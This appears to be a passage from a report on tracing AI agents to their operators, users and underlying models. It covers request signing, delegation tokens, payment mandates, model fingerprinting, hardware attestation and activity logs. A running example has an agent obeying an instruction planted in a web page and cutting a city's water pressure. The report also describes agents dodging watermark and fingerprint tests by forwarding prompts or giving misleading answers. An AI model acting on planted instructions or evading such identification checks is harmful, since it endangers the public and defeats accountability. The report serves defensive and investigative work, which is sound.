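A signature also doesn't cover the body of a request unless the operator chooses to protect it. The body is the data that comes after the headers, such as the contents of a form. If the maintenance company's agent sent a POST setting pump 7 to 4 bar, a compromised proxy could change the 4 to a 9 and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the agent can add a Content-Digest header, which contains a hash of the body, and sign that header as well.

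Meunier and Major don't require this because most automated traffic is GET requests, which rarely have a body, and because the agent would have to hold the whole body in memory to hash it before sending. That is reasonable for a search engine's crawler but a poor default for an agent that buys things or changes settings, because the important facts in its requests are usually in the body. After an incident, the utility could show that the company's key had signed a request to the page for pump 7, but not that the company's agent had asked for 9 bar.

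Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because the protocol has no way to revoke them. Short expiry times limit the use of a copied signature, but they don't stop a thief from making new signatures with a stolen key. The company can delete the key from its directory, but it has no channel for warning sites that have kept a copy of the directory, and those sites will accept the key until they fetch the file again. With the one-day limit in the draft's sample directory, a thief could keep signing requests for up to a day after the company discovered the theft.

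An operator could tell sites to keep copies for only a few minutes, but that would mean many more fetches and more trouble whenever the directory goes down. Meunier and Major therefore say that a site should stop accepting a key if the directory responds and the key isn't in it, but should keep its copy if the directory doesn't respond. Otherwise, one company's outage would cancel its keys everywhere at once. A thief who could also knock the directory offline might therefore be able to use a deleted key for longer.

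### Crediting a request to the wrong party

A site that checks signatures carelessly can attribute a request to the wrong company even when no one has stolen a key. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at mallory.example and sends the utility's portal a signed request that correctly names mallory.example as the Signature-Agent. The portal fetches the key and stores it under its keyid. The attacker then signs another request with the same key but names pumpcare.example as the Signature-Agent. If the portal looks up stored keys by keyid alone, it will find the attacker's key, confirm that the signature is valid and attribute the request to the maintenance company.

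The company can't detect or stop this. The portal never visits the company's directory, so changing or deleting the keys there has no effect. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key together with the address that published it. The portal would then find that pumpcare.example had never published the attacker's key, and would not attribute the request to the company. This takes little effort to get right, but a site's mistake harms a third party that may never hear about it.

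Anyone can also copy someone else's public key and publish it at their own address, as Jonathan Hoyland warned at an IETF meeting in November 2025 (IETF, 2025). The copier can't sign with the key, but could appear to be the source of requests that someone else signed. The current draft makes this harder by requiring every agent to sign its own directory's address. If the maintenance company signs a request that names pumpcare.example, no one can change the name to mallory.example without invalidating the signature.

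Meunier and Major also recommend signing a directory with each key it lists, which someone who had only copied a public key couldn't do. These signatures are optional when a site fetches the directory itself, but required when it gets the keys from a list someone else compiled and wants to use that list to attribute requests to an address. Without them, the site can tell only that two requests came from a holder of the same key.

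### The Signature Agent Card and the registry

A verified address is more useful if the utility can find out whose it is and whom to contact. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) propose that operators publish a Signature Agent Card, a file describing the agent or service that signs the requests. The card builds on an existing OAuth format, so operators who already publish a description in that format have a valid card.

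The maintenance company's card would begin with its own web address, which must match the address where the portal found it. It could then give the agent's name, a page explaining what the agent does, a contact address and the location of the company's keys. A further part is specific to bots. There the company could state:

- whether a user's request sets the agent off or it crawls on its own;
- what it does with the data it collects;
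- how many requests it expects to make, and which pages it usually visits;
- which User-Agent string and IP addresses it uses;
- which name it answers to in robots.txt, and which of the file's rules it follows.

Some of this would help after an incident. If the card listed only the pages that show pressures, a signed request to the page that sets them would stand out, and the utility would have a contact address. But almost every field is optional, and no one checks what the operator enters. An attacker could describe a tool for breaking into pumps as a link checker. The card also has no fields for the test results, past incidents, tools and permissions that Chan and colleagues wanted in their 2024 agent card. It describes a whole service, not an individual instance or user.

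The registry in the same proposal is a text file with one card address on each line. Anyone can publish one on an ordinary file server or on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A registry's operator can keep it private, sign it, or notify subscribers when an entry is added or removed. Hadfield and her co-authors want a registry to record the person or company responsible for each agent. Guerreiro and colleagues don't ask for such a record, and they warn that malicious actors may list properties that aren't theirs. The reliability of an entry therefore depends on how careful its publisher was.

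Their June 2026 text is also unfinished, with notes to settle a format for request rates and to write most of the privacy section. When the IETF took up the signing protocol that September, the card and registry were still an individual proposal.

### From Cloudflare's proposal to an IETF draft

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) describes an early version of the protocol, written for Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare published the proposal on 15 May 2025. Meunier also announced two drafts to the standards community, one on signing and one on key directories. In July the IETF scheduled a preliminary meeting, and the agenda (IETF, 2025) lists speakers from Cloudflare, Google, OpenAI, the BBC and the web-hosting company Vercel.

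The IETF then set up a formal working group on 23 October 2025. Its charter, in *WG Action* (2025), covers crawlers, web archivers and AI agents that fetch pages for people. It excludes interfaces meant for programs, communication between agents, the identity of users and tracking bots' reputations. The exclusion of program interfaces matters a lot for tracing, because an agent that makes a payment or rents a server may never open a page designed for people. The charter gave the group until April 2026 to submit its main specifications for approval.

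Less than two weeks later, at the November meeting in Montreal, several participants questioned whether the group was solving the right problem. According to the IETF minutes, the chairs dropped the detailed presentations and returned to the purpose of the work. Brian Campbell suggested that bots could instead present a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection, which he thought would use fewer resources. The certificate would identify the bot only to the first proxy, whereas a signature inside the request can be passed on to the site behind it. Meunier and Major give this as one reason for their design.

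Other objections concerned identification itself more than cryptography. Daniel Gillmor imagined Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, using a bot to check the prices a site shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the site can show it different prices. Alissa Cooper doubted that knowing who runs a bot is a good guide to how it will behave. Mark Nottingham, who had made the original case for the work, acknowledged that reputations would build up over time and might favour a few large bots.

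These are strong objections to requiring every program on the web to sign its requests, but they are weaker against a voluntary protocol, and Meunier and Major leave each site to decide how to treat unsigned requests. Under a voluntary protocol, though, the people an investigator most wants to find can choose not to sign. As more sites require signatures, signatures become more useful for tracing, but it also becomes harder for Gillmor's price checker to operate.

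Eric Rescorla, who had argued in Montreal for protecting anonymous browsing, later helped to write an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026). It would let a site tell wanted traffic from unwanted traffic and limit traffic volume without tying a request to a particular sender. The IETF scheduled forty minutes each for this scheme and Web Bot Auth in July (IETF, 2026). A site that only wants to avoid being overwhelmed may prefer the anonymous scheme. The water utility would learn less from that scheme after an attack because it would have no address to follow.

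The working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, five months after it had hoped to finish. Their previous draft had merged the two from 2025. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change before the IETF approves it as a standard. The September version expires on 5 March 2027 unless Meunier and Major replace it. Companies haven't waited for the standard, and Cloudflare was already accepting signatures in July 2025.

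The IETF met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026, and Flanagan found that the identity of AI agents came up repeatedly. The groups responsible for OAuth and for identifying software across different systems held a joint session. A preliminary session covered delegation between agents and ways to trace their interactions, neither of which Web Bot Auth is designed to handle.

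## Linking an agent to the person or organisation it acts for

Many agents use a person's login. If the maintenance company's agent signs in to the utility's portal with an engineer's password and changes a pump's pressure, the log will show the engineer making the change. An investigator can't tell from the log which of them did it. A signed request would add the company's domain name but wouldn't show who gave the agent its instructions. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

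A user can delegate part of her authority to an agent, which then carries a signed record of the grant. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that this record name the user and the agent separately, so that a service can log both. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online logins.

### One purchase, from user to shop

Priya, an engineer at the maintenance company, asks the company's buying agent to get a new seal for pump 7. The buying agent passes the job to a sub-agent that specialises in pump parts, and the sub-agent orders the seal from an online shop. Each agent should receive no more authority than the person or agent that gave it the job.

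| Who | What they hold or receive | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | An ID token from the company's login server, showing who she is | Spend up to €5,000 a month |
| Buying agent | An access token naming Priya and the agent | Buy pump parts this week, up to €500 |
| Sub-agent | A narrower token naming Priya and both agents | Buy one seal in the next hour, up to €200 |
| Shop | The sub-agent's token and an order | Charge €140 for one seal |

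A token here is a short signed file. After Priya signs in and approves the task, the login server issues the buying agent's token. The buying agent later sends that token back and asks for a narrower one for the sub-agent, a procedure known as token exchange. The sub-agent's token might contain the following, where "max_eur" is a made-up field:

```
{
  "iss": "login.pumpcare.example",
  "aud": "seals.example",
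  "sub": "priya",
  "act": { "sub": "parts-finder",
           "act": { "sub": "buying-agent" } },
  "scope": "order:pump-seal",
  "max_eur": 200,
  "exp": 1796108400
}
```

The first two lines name the server that issued the token and the shop that may accept it. "sub" identifies the person who granted the authority, and "act" identifies the agent now using it, with the earlier agent nested inside. "exp" is the expiry time.

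The shop checks that the login server signed the token, that the token hasn't expired and that it names the shop, and then compares the order with the limits. The shop should also make the sub-agent sign a new message with its own key, because otherwise anyone who copied the token could use it.

As Reece (2026) explains in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, the shop has to consider separately whether the agent may place orders at all and whether Priya may charge this particular account. If the shop checks only the agent's permission, someone could trick the agent into charging another customer. If the agent inherits all of Priya's permissions, an attacker who takes it over gets them too.

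The shop sees the €200 limit but not the €500 grant behind it, so it can't check for itself that the limit is lower than the grant. It has to trust the login server to have compared them.

Some token formats let an agent restrict what a token allows without contacting the server. A macaroon, for example, ends in a keyed hash, which depends on a secret key as well as on the message. To add a limit such as "€200 at most", the buying agent hashes the limit with the old hash as the key, then replaces the old hash with the result. The sub-agent can add more limits in the same way, but it can't remove one because it can't work out the earlier hash. Someone who knows the original key can check the token by repeating the hashes and comparing the results. Another format, Biscuits, uses public-key signatures, so a shop can check the token without holding a secret.

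This saves time but makes a grant harder to cancel. If Priya changes her mind, the login server can stop issuing tokens, but it may have no record of the one the sub-agent has. South describes the problem as largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token. A token valid for one order would cap Priya's loss at €200.

The company could also ask Priya to approve the final order. Under the CIBA standard, the agent asks the login server for approval, the server prompts Priya on her phone, and the agent continues other work while it waits. Reece wants each approval to cover the exact action and work only once. A record of the approval would help establish whether a human directed the act, though it can't show that Priya understood what she approved. South warns that people who receive too many of these prompts start approving them by reflex.

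A token proves little if the agent can use the shop without one. For example, if the agent can use a browser in which Priya is already logged in to the shop, it can place an order without presenting a token. A valid token then shows what Priya allowed, but not that the agent used it to place the order.

### Three ways to vouch for an agent

In Priya's purchase, the login server vouches for everyone involved. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the evidence among three tokens. The login provider signs an ID token for the user. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can hold the kinds of attributes that Chan and his co-authors proposed. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which contains the limits on what the agent may do, an expiry date and references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes.

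A delegation token signed by the user is better evidence of what she approved than an ordinary access token. A login server could issue an access token for something she never approved, but it couldn't forge her signature. However, she would have to look after a signing key, which an ordinary password login doesn't require.

Both versions build on OAuth and work well inside one company. They are harder to use with a shop that doesn't know the company's login server. Priya could open an account with the shop and authorise the agent through the shop's own server, but she would have to do this again for every shop. South and colleagues compare this process to setting up a new email client. If she doesn't open an account, the shop has to accept a token from a server it has no reason to trust.

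Verifiable credentials, a standard from the web standards body W3C, don't require a shared login provider. A credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to anyone. It often refers to a decentralised identifier (DID), which the holder creates without a central registrar. The DID leads to a document listing the holder's public key. The maintenance company could sign a credential stating that its buying agent may spend €500 on pump parts. The shop would send the agent a random number, and the agent would sign it to show that it held the key named in the credential. The shop could check both signatures without contacting the company.

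But anyone can create a DID and sign credentials with it, so the shop still has to find out whether the issuer is the maintenance company. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for agents, *AgentDID*, and tested it on an Ethereum test network, where delays stayed within seconds and fees below a dollar. The checking party also tests the agent's current context and workload, because a credential can go out of date. They assume in their security analysis that whoever sets up the agent and whoever issues its credentials behave correctly, which an investigator can't assume about a suspect.

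SPIFFE is a standard for workload identity, which means giving each running program, or workload, a name. A small program on each server checks details of any process that asks for an identity, such as the user account it runs under, the software image it came from and the cloud machine it is on. If these match the company's records, the process receives a short-lived certificate with a name such as spiffe://pumpcare.example/buying-agent. According to Otsuka and colleagues, this can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of one agent, which would help establish which copy acted.

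The certificate doesn't mention Priya. The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is developing ways to pass workload identities along chains of services. One draft submitted to the group would tie each agent to an owner, but its security section was still unwritten in April 2026.

Block, a payments company, nevertheless uses workload identity in production, running SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together. This is good evidence that the approach works within a company, but an outside shop can't inspect Block's servers and has to trust what Block says is running on them.

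| Design | Who vouches for whom | Names the user? | Difficulty between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth-style tokens | A login server vouches for the user and her grant to the agent | Yes | The shop must trust the server, or the user must sign in at each shop |
| Verifiable credentials | An issuer, such as an employer, vouches for the agent | Only if the issuer includes her | Anyone can be an issuer |
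| Workload identity | A company's infrastructure vouches for a running program | No, unless another token does | Outsiders can't check the machines |

A company can combine these designs. It might identify the buying agent with SPIFFE, record Priya's grant with OAuth, and give the agent a credential to show the shop.

### Strangers and legal entity identifiers

In every design, a shop still has to identify a company it has never dealt with. Reece divides this problem into getting the company's public key, which software can do, and finding out whose key it is. The second part requires someone to connect the key to a real organisation at least once, whatever the protocol. After that, the company can sign each new key with the old one, so the shop doesn't need to repeat the identity check.

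Legal entity identifiers (LEIs) could help with the first check. An LEI is a 20-character code for a company or other organisation. LEIs are widely used in financial reporting, and a foundation called GLEIF oversees the system. A verifiable LEI puts the code in a signed credential. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a GLEIF paper that proposes using these credentials when agents make payments.

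With an LEI, the shop would know that a key belonged to a particular registered company, not just to whoever had bought the domain pumpcare.example. The LEI wouldn't identify Priya or help with private shoppers, and a shell company could have one too.

Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service trace authority through several agents back to the original person. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If one company's token allows "order:parts" and the next company's allows "purchase:limited", software can't tell whether the second permission is narrower than the first.

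### Payment networks

Card networks start with an advantage because shops and banks already deal with them. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth. The agent's developer registers with the network, which publishes the agent's key in its directory. A shop that finds the key there knows the network has registered the agent, whereas an ordinary Web Bot Auth key shows only which domain published it.

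Each signature also carries a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a nonce, which is optional in Web Bot Auth. The shop can have Cloudflare do the checks. Visa also lets the agent tell the shop whether the customer has an account there or has visited before.

After a fraudulent purchase, investigators could go from the shop's record to the registered agent and the card network, and from there to the bank and the cardholder. This is probably the most practical route to a person in any of these schemes, because banks already have to verify their customers' identities. However, it leads to whoever pays, which in Priya's case is her employer. It also doesn't help the water utility, because an attacker doesn't need a card to try default passwords.

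A registered agent can still buy something that nobody asked for. AP2, a payment protocol that Google introduced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, adds evidence of what the user approved. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent could buy the seal while Priya was away from her desk:

1. Priya reads the limits on a screen that no language model controls and signs them. The signed limits, called open mandates, include the agent's public key.
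2. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs its contents and price.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates, one for the basket and one for the payment. Each contains a hash of the basket that the shop signed.
4. The company that holds the card details checks the payment against Priya's limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The shop checks the basket against her limits and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts.

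If Priya disputes the €140, the bank can compare her limits with the basket, the payment and the receipts. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign the limits on her behalf, but this evidence is weaker because the bank then has only the provider's claim that she approved them. The protocol has no rules yet for passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't cover the sub-agent in Priya's purchase.

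Mastercard released a similar specification, *Verifiable Intent*, in March 2026. Software enforces limits on amount, payee and merchant, but treats brand, colour and size as background information. An agent could therefore buy the wrong size of seal from an approved merchant and still pass every check.

Few purchases go through agents so far. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners live in October 2026 and expected to double that number within months, but its chief executive expected the business to remain "very small" over the following year. Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of online purchases at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value, so the average agent purchase was about half the usual size. These estimates don't show how many agent purchases carried a signature or a mandate.

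### What delegation reveals about the user

The records that lead an investigator to Priya could also lead advertisers and data brokers to her. Flanagan points out that web tracking already shows which sites people visit, but an agent's instructions can show what they want and why. Her example is a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs to know all of this, but an identifier that stays the same across services would let several companies combine what they know.

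Even one detail can be costly. A shop that knew Priya's agent could spend €200 might charge €199 for the seal.

Login providers may see the most of an agent's activity. South and colleagues warn that a company such as Google or Facebook could follow an agent from one service to the next because it handles every login. Verifiable credentials avoid this if the service can check them without contacting the issuer.

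Selective disclosure is the main technical way to limit what a credential reveals. The issuer adds a random string to each detail in the credential, hashes each result and signs the list of hashes. The agent shows the shop only the necessary details and their random strings. The shop hashes each detail with its string and checks that the result is on the signed list. The random strings stop the shop from discovering a hidden detail by hashing likely guesses. IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026) is a draft format for such credentials. AP2 uses the same technique and requires agents to reveal only the limits that each recipient needs. If Priya's €200 limit applies to the payment mandate, the card company can check it without the shop seeing it.

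This hides the details, but the signature and the list of hashes are the same every time, so two shops that compared records could tell they had dealt with the same customer. Priya could avoid this by using a new credential and key for each purchase, or a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince the shop that she had a valid credential without showing it. South considers such proofs promising but hard to fit into existing standards. Neither method would help much if the seal had to be delivered to her home, because the address would identify her.

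Another reply is to give keys to roles instead of people, as Meunier and Major suggest for signed requests. South and colleagues similarly propose separate credentials for an assistant's work and personal tasks. If the agent signed with the purchasing department's key, the shop would learn only that someone in the department had sent it, and the company could look up Priya's name if necessary. In a company with one buyer, the role would identify the person. Role keys also leave the investigator dependent on the company's records, which is a serious weakness if the company is the suspect. Private shoppers have no department, but a deployer could sign for all its users with one key and keep their names in its own records.

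Hadfield and her co-authors propose a neutral third party that would release sensitive data only through due legal process. Card payments already work roughly this way. A shop may see only a substitute for the card number, while the police can require the bank to identify the cardholder. The third party would still hold the names, however, and its records would attract both thieves and governments. The protection would also depend on the law. A government with weak courts could unmask its critics, and one that ignored foreign requests could shelter someone who had attacked a utility abroad.

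Many services don't need the name of the person or organisation an agent acts for. Flanagan notes that a service can often confirm that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. A shop selling a €140 seal needs a payment and a delivery address. A water utility has a much better reason to insist on an engineer's name before it lets an agent change a city's water pressure.

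## Linking an agent to the model it runs on

Suppose again that the maintenance company's agent follows an instruction planted in a supplier's web page and lowers the city's water pressure. The utility can use a signature to trace the action to the company and a delegation token to trace it to Priya. Neither the signature nor the token shows which model read the planted text, because the company's key signs whatever the agent's software sends.

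Investigators need to know which model an agent runs on, partly because other companies use the same model. If it follows planted instructions that another model would ignore, every agent built on it may have the same weakness, and the utility would want to warn other water companies. The developer might withdraw that version of the model and would need to know which agents run on it. Investigators also need to know which developer to ask for records of the agent's calls to the model.

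### What the deployer declares

The weakest evidence of which model an agent runs on is the deployer's word. The deployer writes the model's name and version in the agent's ID and signs it, which takes almost no effort. As with any claim in an ID, the signature shows who made the claim but doesn't establish that it is true. The ID could link to a model card, the developer's description of the model, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card doesn't cryptographically guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

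Adding a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to an agent's ID may not make the link to the model more reliable. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier design in which the ID contains such a hash and an outside issuer vouches for it. Nothing in that design compares the hash with the model that is running, so an attacker who took over the issuer could have it approve a substitute model.

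Asking an agent which model it runs on doesn't help much. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models to identify themselves, ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 answers named the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, all ten times.

### Testing what the model writes

A tester can look for evidence in the model's output instead. AgentDID, the credential system built by Xu and colleagues, relies on a watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer builds into the text a model produces. Anyone can detect the pattern, but only someone with the developer's private key can create it. Before issuing a credential that names a model, the issuer does the following:

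1. It obtains the public information needed to detect that model's watermark.
2. It sends the agent a new prompt.
3. It runs the detector on the agent's reply.
4. If it finds the watermark, it accepts the claim and signs the credential.

The issuer has to trust the developer's watermark, and everyone who later sees the credential has to trust the issuer. The agent could cheat by forwarding the prompt to the claimed model, returning the watermarked reply, and then doing its real work with another model. AgentDID's later checks of the agent's context and workload wouldn't catch this, because they don't test the model. Xu and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the watermark test.

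A service can't make developers add watermarks, so Yan and colleagues use existing differences between models. They ask multiple-choice questions with no right answer, presented as a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep out bots. In one example, they asked four models 20 times each to choose an African animal.

| Model | Zebra | Giraffe | Lion | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
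| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The service records such counts in advance and adds one to each so that no answer has a probability of zero. The question had six options, including two that no model chose, so the estimated probability of "elephant" is 19/26 for Claude-Sonnet-5 and 1/26 for GPT-5.6-Luna. An answer of "elephant" is 19 times as likely from Claude-Sonnet-5 as from GPT-5.6-Luna. The service multiplies the probabilities for all the agent's answers and picks the model with the highest product.

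Ten questions were enough to identify the right model out of 25 in 99% of trials on average. With seven models running in four real agent programs, accuracy was 94.1% after ten answers and 99.7% after thirty. The lowest accuracy after ten answers was 67.1%, for Claude-Sonnet-5 in OpenClaw, a popular agent program. OpenClaw warns its model that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the answers. Answering thirty questions costs the agent's side about 14 cents, and adding a new model to the records costs the service at most about $17.

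The test is less reliable for models that the service hasn't recorded. When Yan and colleagues removed five of the 25 models from the records, the test recognised them as unknown 89.9% of the time and otherwise matched them to the wrong model. The setting they used also rejected known models about 5% of the time. An agent that knows the purpose of the questions can refuse to answer or give misleading answers. Its deployer would have good reason to want this, because a hostile website that identifies the model can choose the planted instructions most likely to work on it. The questions are also of little use once an agent has stopped running, since testing its replacement shows only which model the company uses now.

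An attacker is unlikely to take such a test willingly. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that collect evidence while an agent attacks them. One decoy offers what look like access keys for electricity substations. To get them, the agent must name its model and write several short documents, such as a risk assessment. Software then breaks the writing into sequences of two to five characters and compares their frequencies with those in samples from 15 known models.

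Two of the decoys identified the right model in 90% to 92% of attacks by using the declared name where it was plausible and the writing style otherwise. Most of this accuracy came from the declared names. Writing style alone was right only 36% to 54% of the time, depending on the decoy and on whether the attacker's task or software was new to the classifier. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while writing style was still right 77% of the time. The 77% probably overstates how well writing style works in general, because style had been right 81% of the time for the same six models when they weren't told to lie.

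The water utility would have needed a decoy in place before the attack, because its ordinary log of guessed passwords contains almost no prose to analyse. Attackers that use web pages may leave other clues. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports identifying the models behind browser agents from their actions on a page, with scores of up to 96% across 14 models.

### Whether a model took part at all

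The utility may not know whether its attacker is an AI agent or an ordinary script. A valid credential doesn't prove that the attacker is an agent, because a script can use an agent's key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes testing whether a language model is taking part in an interaction, whoever runs the model.

The service keeps a private collection of story templates. For each test, it fills a template with random names and values to produce a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, then adds a question about the report. The service already has the facts, so a short program can compute the answer from them. The client receives only the report and the question, and has to understand both to answer.

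Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. A script that looked for text near the question's keywords scored 21%, and one that used fixed patterns to extract facts scored 4%. The models typically took 1.4 to 6.1 seconds per question and used an average of 1,647 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Creating a test and checking the answer took the server about a third of a millisecond.

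These scripts were simple, and a programmer who collected enough of the tests might work out the templates and write a better script. Xu and Li recommend replacing the templates periodically. A larger problem is that an attacker can use a model to pass the test once and then run a script instead. More frequent tests would make this harder, but they would also burden honest agents.

Xu and Li also tried to distinguish people, scripts and agents by how they used a shopping website. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on shopping tasks that weren't in their training data. The data came from only twelve people, six script set-ups and three agent set-ups, so the result is weak evidence about the wider web.

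Xu and Li's proposed scoring system is also flawed because it gives the maximum score of 100 to any client that passes the test or presents a verified agent declaration. A script with a genuine agent's key would therefore score 100 without taking the test, even though they designed the test partly because scripts can use such credentials.

### Weight hashes and hardware attestation

The strongest evidence comes from the machine that runs the model. Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or change. The processor can also provide attestation, a signed statement of what software it loaded there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works when the protected area includes the graphics chips that run most models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private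 Semantic Computations* (2026) adds a check of the model itself. Together, the steps would be:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. The server starts in protected mode, and its main processor and graphics chips produce signed reports of their state.
3. The protected software hashes the weights when it starts.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The server returns a signed statement containing that number and the hash, and the verifier compares the hash with the published one.
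5. For each answer, the server signs a statement that ties the hash to the input, the deployer's standing instructions and the output.

Changing a single weight would change the hash, so a match identifies the exact model. Hashing a large model can be slow, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes using the graphics chips to speed it up. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), protected mode slows most queries by less than 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the slowdown approaches zero for larger models.

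The verifier still has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that the cloud company must protect the machines from physical tampering. Nvidia's system also doesn't cover models on other companies' chips, such as Google's TPUs. The main obstacle is that outsiders can't turn on or check attestation unless the company hosting the model lets them.

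A zero-knowledge proof could show which model produced an answer without relying on trusted hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient existing system takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a model takes to process the prompt. That system also proves the result for a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, which can give different answers from the version the company runs.

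Attestation of the model doesn't cover what the agent's other software does with the model's answer. If the model writes "set pump 7 to 4 bar", unprotected software could still send a request for 9 bar. To rule this out, the company would have to run the agent's software in a protected area too, and keep the key that signs its requests there. After the pressure drop, the company could still use the statement in step 5 to show that the planted instruction reached the model and what the model wrote in response, if it had kept the input.

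### Mixed models, private models and intermediaries

An agent may plan with an expensive model and pass routine steps to a cheaper one, so a single model name in its ID would be wrong for some of its actions. Multiple-choice tests could also give wrong results, because the calculation in *CAPTA* assumes that one model gave all the answers. Attestation of each answer would solve this if every host offered it. Otherwise, investigators depend on the company's own records of which model it used for each step.

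A private model is even harder to identify. The night-time attacker might download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, fine-tune it for break-ins and run it on a home computer. No model company would have an account to search. The hash of the new weights would not match any published hash, and the attacker would have no reason to provide attestation. Yan and colleagues expect their test to treat a fine-tuned model as a different one if its preferences have changed enough, so the result might be "unknown" or the name of an unrelated model. Investigators could save any text the attacker wrote in a decoy and look for the same style in later attacks, but Pasquini and colleagues tested this only on widely available models. If the police seized the computer, they could hash and test the weights directly.

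The maintenance company might also buy access to a model through a relay, an intermediary that forwards requests to the model's host. The relay can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, and the company would then unknowingly name the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 unofficial endpoints, and nearly half failed a check of whether they served the model they claimed to offer.

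An auditor who can use the developer's official service can compare its answers with the relay's. *KBF* (2026) reports catching all 155 substitutions that would have saved a relay money, with no false alarms in 16 control tests. For open-weight models, the auditor can instead run a copy of the advertised model and measure how unlikely that model would be to write each of the relay's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses this method. Honest providers use different settings, which tends to shift this measure for all their answers, so the auditor corrects for the shift and then counts the answers that still stand out.

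When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time, and each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it detected essentially none of the substitutions. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) also found that the software and settings behind an endpoint can keep changing while the provider regards the model as the same. A failed audit therefore doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to ask the relay for its records.

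Investigators would need those records even if the relay were honest. The developer may see only the relay's account, which could carry requests from thousands of customers. Investigators would have to match the relay's records with the developer's to find the maintenance company's requests.

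## What activity logs record and how they are joined

An investigator can match two companies' records only if both companies kept them and the records share something, such as an identifier. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs of an agent's inputs and outputs by default, covering both the model and the software around it.

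### One action in two logs

Suppose the maintenance company's agent reads the supplier's web page and then lowers the pressure at pump 7. A useful record of that action would have eight fields. The company, as deployer, can fill in most of them, and the utility, as the service, can fill in others.

| Field | Contents | In the company's log? | In the utility's log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:07 UTC, 1 December 2026 | Yes | Yes |
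| Instance | helper-4.2:7f3a91c0 | Yes | Only if the agent sends it |
| Model version | The exact release that chose the action | Yes, unless a relay hides it | No |
| Input | The supplier's page, including the planted instruction | Yes | No |
| Tool call | "Set pump 7 to 2 bar" | As the agent sent it | As it arrived |
| Result | "Accepted", then a fall in pressure | The reply only | The reply and the fall in pressure |
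| Authority used | Priya's grant, with its limits and expiry time | Yes | Only what the token contains |
| Parent action | The step in which the agent read the page | Yes | Only if the agent sends it |

The utility's log alone would show an authorised request to lower the pressure. The request would look the same whether Priya had asked for the change, the agent had misunderstood her or a stranger had planted the instruction. The company's log would show the planted instruction, but not that half the city lost pressure.

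Comparing the logs can also reveal that something changed a request on the way, which neither log shows alone. For example, the company's log might have a request for 4 bar while the utility's has one for 9 bar.

Chan and colleagues note in their January 2024 paper that a service can study its own logs to find abuse and improve its API. They expect a deployer's logs to be more useful for learning how a tool affected the agent, and a service's logs for learning how the tool affected everything else.

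### Levels of detail

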